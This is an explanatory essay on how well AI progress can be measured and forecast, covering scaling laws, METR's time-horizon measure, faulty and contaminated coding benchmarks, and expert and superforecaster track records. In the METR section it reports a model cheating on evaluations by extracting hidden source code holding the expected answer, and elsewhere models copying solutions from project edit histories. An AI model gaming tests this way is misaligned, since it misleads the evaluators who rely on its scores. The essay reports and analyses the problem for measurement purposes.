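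On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, they used models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times more. The large model scored 25.9%. A standard scaling law predicted about half that, while the version that used hints came within 3 points. The hints here came from a second model, which was given the solution and influenced each token. Across several families of models and three mathematics and expert-knowledge benchmarks, revealing parts of the solution cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

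The large models already existed and the team left their scores out of the fit, so these were not forecasts of unknown results. The method also needs a worked solution or help from a stronger model, so it can't predict when AI will solve a problem that nobody has solved.

Scaling laws are also limited in commercial use because companies train their models further after the text-prediction stage. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that this further training can make models with similar compute differ widely. A law fitted to one company's models may not predict a rival's well, or that company's next model if it changes its training methods.

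### METR's time horizon

Scaling laws relate performance to compute, but people usually want to know when AI will reach a given capability. The best-known attempt to track AI progress over time comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

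METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. For each system METR fits a curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time a human needs in minutes, α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that α is 6 and β is 1. For a 64-minute task, log₂ t is 6, so the right side is zero, p is 50%, and the time horizon is 64 minutes. The same system would complete 88% of 16-minute tasks and 12% of 256-minute tasks. For a customer who needs 80% reliability, the system's horizon is about 24 minutes.

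METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. It adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length.

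Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon among leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if this continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fitting method doesn't create the exponential trend, because release dates aren't used to fit the curves.

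But the choice of tasks affects the speed of the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some tasks and added others, for a total of 228. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a very small, biased sample.

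### Why the range ran out

METR can locate a system's 50% point only if the tasks include some that the system usually fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. The January set had 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

The results became very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the wide interval left it unclear whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

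Cheating further complicated measurement in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. Its estimate of the model's capabilities depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

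| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Nguyen and Fithian say the longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, so the 71-hour and 270-hour figures come from extending the fitted curve well beyond any task METR gave the model. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

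None of the scoring rules solves the problem either. An attempt in which the model steals the answer doesn't show whether it can do the task. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But a month before METR published the new version, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the link between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is might not hold for longer tasks.

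### Why is it hard to establish what a model can do today?

Even without extrapolation, a score depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself, as the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 showed. METR saw a smaller effect when it changed its own test software. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new.

Test questions may also have been in a model's training data, a problem called *contamination*. While testing GPT-4, OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, had accidentally got into the training data, so it dropped the benchmark from its report. Contamination is hard to avoid when researchers build tests from public material, because companies also train on that material.

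SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and faulty questions. OpenAI released this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024, after three software engineers had checked each one. Each problem comes from a real bug or request in a public software project. The model gets a description and the code, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. Companies soon routinely used the benchmark to advertise new models.

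OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if the model had given that function another name. Other tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.

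The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, which it had chosen because o3 struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A programmer who could do everything except guess unstated requirements would therefore score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Someone fitting a trend to those scores might have concluded that AI was nearing its limit in programming, when much of the remaining gap came from the test.

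GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought the release notes that introduced the setting. OpenAI then looked for memorised answers and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original human fixes for some problems. So the faulty tests made scores too low and contamination made them too high, and a single percentage doesn't show how large either effect was.

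OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. On its 731 public problems, the leading score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, in a separate review, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

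A score of 80.3% is about 587 problems. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could pass some because their faulty tests accepted incomplete fixes, and it may have passed others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' edit histories.

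OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, which is a reason to be careful with its verdicts. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. The two audits used different criteria, and both found enough faults to outweigh a difference of a few points between two models.

### Which of the four questions can measurement answer?

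Careful tests are the best way to find out whether a present system can do something. To test whether a model can check proofs, a researcher can use proofs that no model has seen, have several experts mark them, and report the prompt, tools and number of attempts. The result will apply to that model under those conditions. The audits found faults in SWE-bench Verified that three expert checks per problem had missed, which shows how much work careful testing takes.

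A test can also show that a task is possible *in principle* for systems of a given design, since one model completing it without cheating is enough. Showing that no such system will ever succeed would require a proof, because even if every model fails, the cause may be the training, the prompt or the test.

Benchmarks are much weaker evidence about ordinary use. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its contractors lack much of the knowledge that people doing real jobs have about their projects. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when software scored it. Its November update included tasks that call for more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them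 useful. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in everyday work than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing.

Forecasts for *a given date* work only while the trend lasts. With a scaling law, forecasters must also predict how much compute companies will buy and whether they will keep the same training recipe. METR's trend avoids this by plotting results directly against time, but its speed has changed. At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By November the reported figure was about a working week, or 40 hours. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the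 old trend's forecast seems to have been too low by a factor of about two.

The choice of trend matters just as much for the next forecast. A month of work is about 160 hours, or two doublings from 40 hours. AI would reach that level around June 2027 at the reported rate of 3.6 months per doubling, but not until January 2028 at the older rate of seven months. Forecasters can't determine from past data which rate will hold, or whether either will.

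## How accurate were machine learning researchers about dated milestones?

Much of what people want to know about AI has no history of measurements from which to draw a trend line. The alternative is to ask researchers what they expect. AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016 by writing to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Enough of the dates they predicted have now passed to check how accurate the predictions were.

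In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 tasks. Some were physical, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans or assembling any Lego set. Others involved writing, such as a school history essay that would earn high marks or a novel that would reach the New York Times bestseller list. Several were games, including StarCraft, Angry Birds and the World Series of Poker. AI Impacts repeated these questions with few changes in 2022 and 2023, and by 2023 the list had 39 tasks (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Each person saw only four tasks, which still produced about 250 estimates per task.

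A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could take less than a year to build a system that does it, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. AI Impacts asked each respondent about dates in one of two ways. In the *fixed-probability* version, respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the *fixed-year* version, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

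### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts six and a half years after the survey, using the median answers to the fixed-probability questions. He allowed for the year a laboratory might need to carry out a task that was already feasible, so he compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

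To calculate a Brier score, he credited the researchers with one probability for each task, which was the highest whose date had arrived, or 10% if none had. For laundry, the median forecasts were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%. Only the first two dates had arrived, so he used 50%.

| Chance credited to the researchers | Milestones | Judged met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
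| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is then

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.21

Levermore considers this score fairly good. It is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, but that is easy to beat when fewer than a third of the events happen. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks, but guessed that about nine of the 32 would be met, could have given each task a 28% chance and scored 0.22.

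The researchers were good at judging the overall pace. When Levermore multiplied the time until each of their dates by 1.5, the score worsened to about 0.27, and when he divided it by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.29. They were less good at judging which tasks would come first. AI achieved four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. Their score was better than the average of about 0.27 for a random ordering, but barely better than the score from giving every task the same chance.

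They also tended to overestimate progress in games and underestimate it in language and code. The four tasks they wrongly thought at least 50% likely were StarCraft, Angry Birds, beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and laundry. Five of the six tasks that surprised them involved language or code, such as transcribing speech as well as a person and writing simple Python programs. Levermore likewise concludes that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

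The score also depends on Levermore's judgments about which milestones had been met. His 90% confidence interval for the number met runs from 7 to 15, even though he was judging what had already happened. If he had marked the school essay as met instead of unmet, the Brier score would have risen to 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for giving every task a 28% chance.

His method of rounding probabilities down doesn't seem to have hurt the researchers, though he thinks it was unfair to them. Interpolating linearly between their dates to get the probability at five and a half years gives a score of 0.22, whether or not the essay milestone counts as met. So the researchers did somewhat better than a coin toss, and about as well as someone who knew only the average.

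### Why did the next survey look so much worse?

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same 32 forecasts and was far more impressed. He compared the year AI first met each milestone with the researchers' median date, and counted six that came earlier than predicted and six that came later. On his reading, only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 10% to 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by then, and it hadn't. He counted the essay milestone as met in 2023, the year they had predicted.

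Alexander then looked at the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts asked the same questions of authors at the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had also answered in 2016. By his count, AI had met nine of the milestones by the time he wrote in 2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents had predicted.

| Milestone | First met, according to Alexander | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
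|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort previously unseen objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
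| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

The first three milestones had already been met when AI Impacts sent out the 2022 survey. In 2019 the program Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series champion, and all three judges who graded the milestones agreed that this met the poker milestone. The 2022 respondents still expected it to take another five years.

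Alexander considered whether this was a trick question, since people who see an old achievement on a list of future milestones may assume that the survey means something harder. ChatGPT provided a way to check, because it came out three months after the survey closed and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which nobody could have assumed were already settled. The researchers had predicted that those five would take between four and ten years. If OpenAI could release ChatGPT within three months, the tasks were probably already feasible, by the survey's definition, when the researchers answered.

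ChatGPT caused all five misses. Anyone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong about all five, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate failures. Alexander's grading also isn't entirely consistent. He counts two further milestones, transcribing speech and building a new view of a scene from a video, as met when he assesses the 2016 forecasts but as unmet when he assesses the 2022 ones. Counting them as met in both would make the 2022 respondents look even worse, since they had predicted 2027 for both.

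Alexander suggests that the two surveys differed because respondents were conveying how hard a task sounded to them, so they would give a task of medium difficulty "five to ten years" whenever they were asked. The typical predicted date was three years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one. It would have stayed the same if the researchers had learned nothing new and kept to their forecasts, and it would have been six years later if they had always named the same number of years ahead. On this view, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because AI happened to achieve the medium tasks at about the time their habitual answer implied. Alexander also found only a weak correlation, between 0.1 and 0.2, between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

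Some of the errors may also have occurred because researchers didn't know about work outside their specialties. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so someone who works on robot arms could be asked about poker without having heard of Pluribus. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, expertise in machine learning is fractionated, and most answers to each question came from people outside the relevant part of the field.

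### How much does the wording matter?

In the 2016 survey, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song gave a median of ten years. Others, asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%. If both groups had held the same stable belief, the second median would have been 50%.

The fixed-year wording usually produces later dates. Levermore compared ten of the tasks and found that this wording gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. The difference can be large for bigger questions. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, which it defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away with the fixed-probability wording and 34 years away with the fixed-year wording. Grace and colleagues don't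 know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they combine the two with equal weight.

This limits what Levermore's score can show, because he used only the fixed-probability answers. The fixed-year version asked about dates at least ten years ahead, so none of those forecasts could be scored in 2023. He also found that the researchers would have scored 0.25, no better than always saying 50%, if they had put every milestone 1.2 times as far away. A modest change in the question could therefore have removed their advantage. The first fixed-year forecasts came due in 2026, so someone could now score them.

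AI Impacts also asks when every *occupation* will be automated. In every survey, respondents have put this more than 50 years later than the automation of every task, though the two sound nearly the same.

| Survey | Response rate | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 17% | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
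| December 2024 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Before the occupation question, respondents estimate dates for automating the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher, and name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also answer the occupation question by estimating when employers will actually replace everybody, although they are instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption.

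Different definitions also make surveys hard to compare. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) survey of 296 machine learning researchers, compared their forecasts with those from 2016. It defines human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively perform *almost* all economically relevant tasks, whereas AI Impacts asks about every task. GovAI's threshold is easier to meet, so if both groups had named the same year, the GovAI respondents would have been predicting slower progress. Readers comparing the two surveys' dates therefore can't tell how much of any difference comes from a change of opinion.

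Two analysts can produce different headline dates from the same survey answers. Each respondent supplies only three points, and the analyst has to fit a curve through them and then combine hundreds of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. The choice of curve matters a good deal for the milestones of the next few years, which lie close to the first of the three points.

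### Which way do the forecasts move?

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for individual tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, with an average shift of one year.

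The date for every task has moved earlier in each survey since the first. Large revisions are sensible after large surprises, but well-calibrated forecasters should be surprised in both directions. We would expect this pattern if researchers were slow to adjust to rapid progress, though there have been only three revisions and the first was tiny.

More recent evidence also suggests that researchers underestimate the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that AI experts had expected less progress than occurred, though they were more accurate than superforecasters. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had a reason to favor this finding, but he reports that his own forecasts were also too low.

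The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top journal by 2066, 50 years away. The 2023 respondents put the same milestone 22 years away, and they expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Within about three years, OpenAI and Alpöge announced solutions to two of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

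Anyone who had planned around these dates would have been badly misled, even though the researchers should have had an advantage in this field, since many of them prove theorems themselves. They seem to have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them, which put folding laundry decades before research mathematics. A strict judge could still object that Alpöge and Claude worked together, or could wait until specialists have finished checking the two proofs. A forecast of 50% by 2050 also leaves some room for success in 2026.

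The 2023 respondents were closer on software. They gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could download a language model and fine-tune it without help. METR's November 2026 results put the best systems' 50% time horizon at about a working week. Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes much less time than that, and the website may be within reach too, so AI seems likely to reach both milestones on time or early. Whether it already has depends on how often it must succeed, which the short task descriptions don't specify.

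AI Impacts ran its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, notes that the answers were by then more than 18 months old. At the recent pace of progress, some forecasts about the next few years are out of date before they are published.

### Can anyone tell when a milestone has been met?

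Levermore and Alexander judged the school essay milestone differently, although they wrote within a few months of each other and both had access to ChatGPT. Wording such as "as well as a human" leaves open which human, how often and under what conditions. *Feasible* is also hard to judge because it refers to what a laboratory could do if it tried. If no leading laboratory has spent a year on Angry Birds, AI's failure to win doesn't show that the researchers were wrong to call it feasible by 2020. Levermore assumes that a task is unmet unless somebody has publicly done it, which he acknowledges probably makes his count too low.

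When a milestone is vague, people can disagree about whether it has already been reached. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already exists and about 4% said nobody can ever build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is too small to show what the field thinks, but it does show that researchers can disagree even when given a definition. If the same people had forecast AGI five years earlier, they would now disagree about whose forecasts were right.

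### Who answers, and how far do they agree?

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys has fallen from 21% to 10%, although the latest survey also went to many more people, with 19,874 invitations. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases concerns about differences between, say, countries, but doesn't show whether people with strong views about AI are more likely to respond. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

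The low response rate is a serious problem for claims about what *the field* believes. It is a smaller problem for Levermore's exercise, which only checks whether the forecasts made by the 352 people who replied in 2016 came true. It matters more when someone uses that record to decide how much to trust a different sample in 2026. The survey fielded in 2024 probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because, as Portfolio reports, those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

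A single date also hides much disagreement. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Suppose half the respondents are certain that a task will take five years and the other half are certain it will take fifty. The average gives a 50% chance of success by year six and still 50% by year forty-nine, a forecast nobody made. *2022 ai expert survey results* describes respondents' actual curves for high-level machine intelligence as covering nearly every combination of date and probability. Many respondents don't realise how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when such intelligence would arrive, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

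Grace and colleagues point out that an average of scattered guesses can still be accurate because individual errors partly cancel out. The 2016 results on overall pace may be an example. But a journalist who calls one machine learning researcher gets a single forecast, not the average. She also cannot use the surveys to find a researcher with a good record, because AI Impacts publishes the data anonymously and four tasks per person would be too few to separate skill from luck.

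### Did theorists do better or worse than experimenters?

These surveys can't show whether theorists were more accurate than other researchers, because neither AI Impacts nor GovAI sampled theorists as a separate group. AI Impacts recruits people who have published at venues such as NeurIPS and ICML, which accept both theoretical and experimental papers. In 2023 it asked people which area of AI they had worked in longest, but Grace and colleagues use the answers to discuss whether progress in each person's area had sped up, not to compare accuracy.

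The choice of venues also meant that theorists would never have been invited if they published only at COLT, the main conference on learning theory, or at STOC and FOCS, where theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work. Even the longer list that AI Impacts has used since 2023 (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR) includes none of these three conferences. The scores therefore come from a mixture of researchers in unknown proportions.

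## Do AI experts forecast benchmark scores better than general forecasters?

AI Impacts asked only AI researchers about its milestones, so its surveys can't show whether other people would have predicted them better. Since 2021, several contests have allowed at least a rough comparison. Most were about benchmark scores, which are easier to grade than a milestone such as writing a good school essay.

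### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher at Berkeley whose group created MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021 the group started a contest to predict the best score any AI would reach on MATH and three other benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

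The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. They did better on the other two benchmarks, slightly underestimating progress in recognising actions in videos and slightly overestimating progress in classifying images altered to fool the model.

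The MATH forecast was wrong partly because of bad luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

Steinhardt doubted that machine learning researchers would have done better than the Hypermind forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% on MATH as early as 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Sarma and colleagues say the contest showed that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. But no researchers registered forecasts in 2021, so the claim about them for that year is based on Steinhardt's memory of his own views and of conversations.

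He also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Minerva's 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their distribution, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score by 2026.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance of a lower score. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, so two results near the middle are consistent with good calibration but don't establish it.

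Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better chains of thought, and thought that together they could easily add 14 points. The actual gain was about 18 points, and most of it seemed to come from sources on his list. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data.

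The result also depended on whether models were allowed to run code. Within weeks of the deadline, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 with this ability had scored 84.3% on MATH. The benchmark's creators had assumed that models would work without a calculator, as students do in these competitions.

Steinhardt then ranked the forecasters:

1. himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, about equally good
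2. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022
3. superforecasters in the same tournament
4. the Hypermind forecasters

The ranking of the two tournament groups was provisional because they had forecast scores for 2024, which was still a year away. Steinhardt compared their forecasts with those on Metaculus as of August 2023. For each benchmark, each group had identified a score that it thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' level and a 15% chance that it would exceed the AI experts' level. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%, respectively. Both groups therefore looked too pessimistic, the superforecasters more so.

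Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing models would already give about 74.2%, so these forecasters don't seem to have followed the research closely.

A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that researchers were worse at forecasting than the professional forecasters. He suggests that his impression changed because in 2022 he was thinking of informal remarks in hallways, whereas the experts in the tournament wrote down probabilities and had a small financial incentive to get them right. He adds that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't. Either way, a researcher's casual remark that a task is years away may be a poor guide to the probability she would give after careful thought.

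The ranking is weak evidence about machine learning researchers in general, since the expert in first place is one person who answered two questions and graded himself. It is also weak evidence about superforecasters. Steinhardt calls the Hypermind group superforecasters, and Sarma and colleagues repeat the label, but someone who took part in both contests thought Hypermind's forecasters were less well informed. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside his range because of this limit. He said he would very likely have missed the MATH result anyway.

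### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change and other risks. They answered questions alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

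By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to results that AI later achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
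| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. If the benchmark figures are the probabilities each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. The four results aren't independent, because they all depend on language models improving quickly. Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

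Some of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing what AI could already do. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% around when those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suspects the AI experts had heard about it but many superforecasters hadn't. The superforecasters raised their estimates in later rounds.

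Another reason, according to Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, is that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Forecasters usually do well to ask how similar claims turned out in the past, but in this case the habit led people to discount new evidence they could have examined directly.

The experts weren't more accurate about technology in general, though. They expected more progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology too, and there they were further from the truth:

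| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Anyone who always expected somewhat more progress than the superforecasters would have been more accurate than them on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have done better because they understood AI, or because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field and optimistic forecasts about AI happened to be more accurate. Their backgrounds may also have influenced their forecasts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement expect AI to advance quickly.

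The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This resembles Tetlock's earlier finding that some knowledge helps but more adds little. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, an earlier review of the evidence, found it unclear whether good general forecasters beat specialists.

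Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favoured these rules because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Questions about AI benchmarks in those years fit neither description, so anyone relying on the overall result would underestimate the value of AI expertise.

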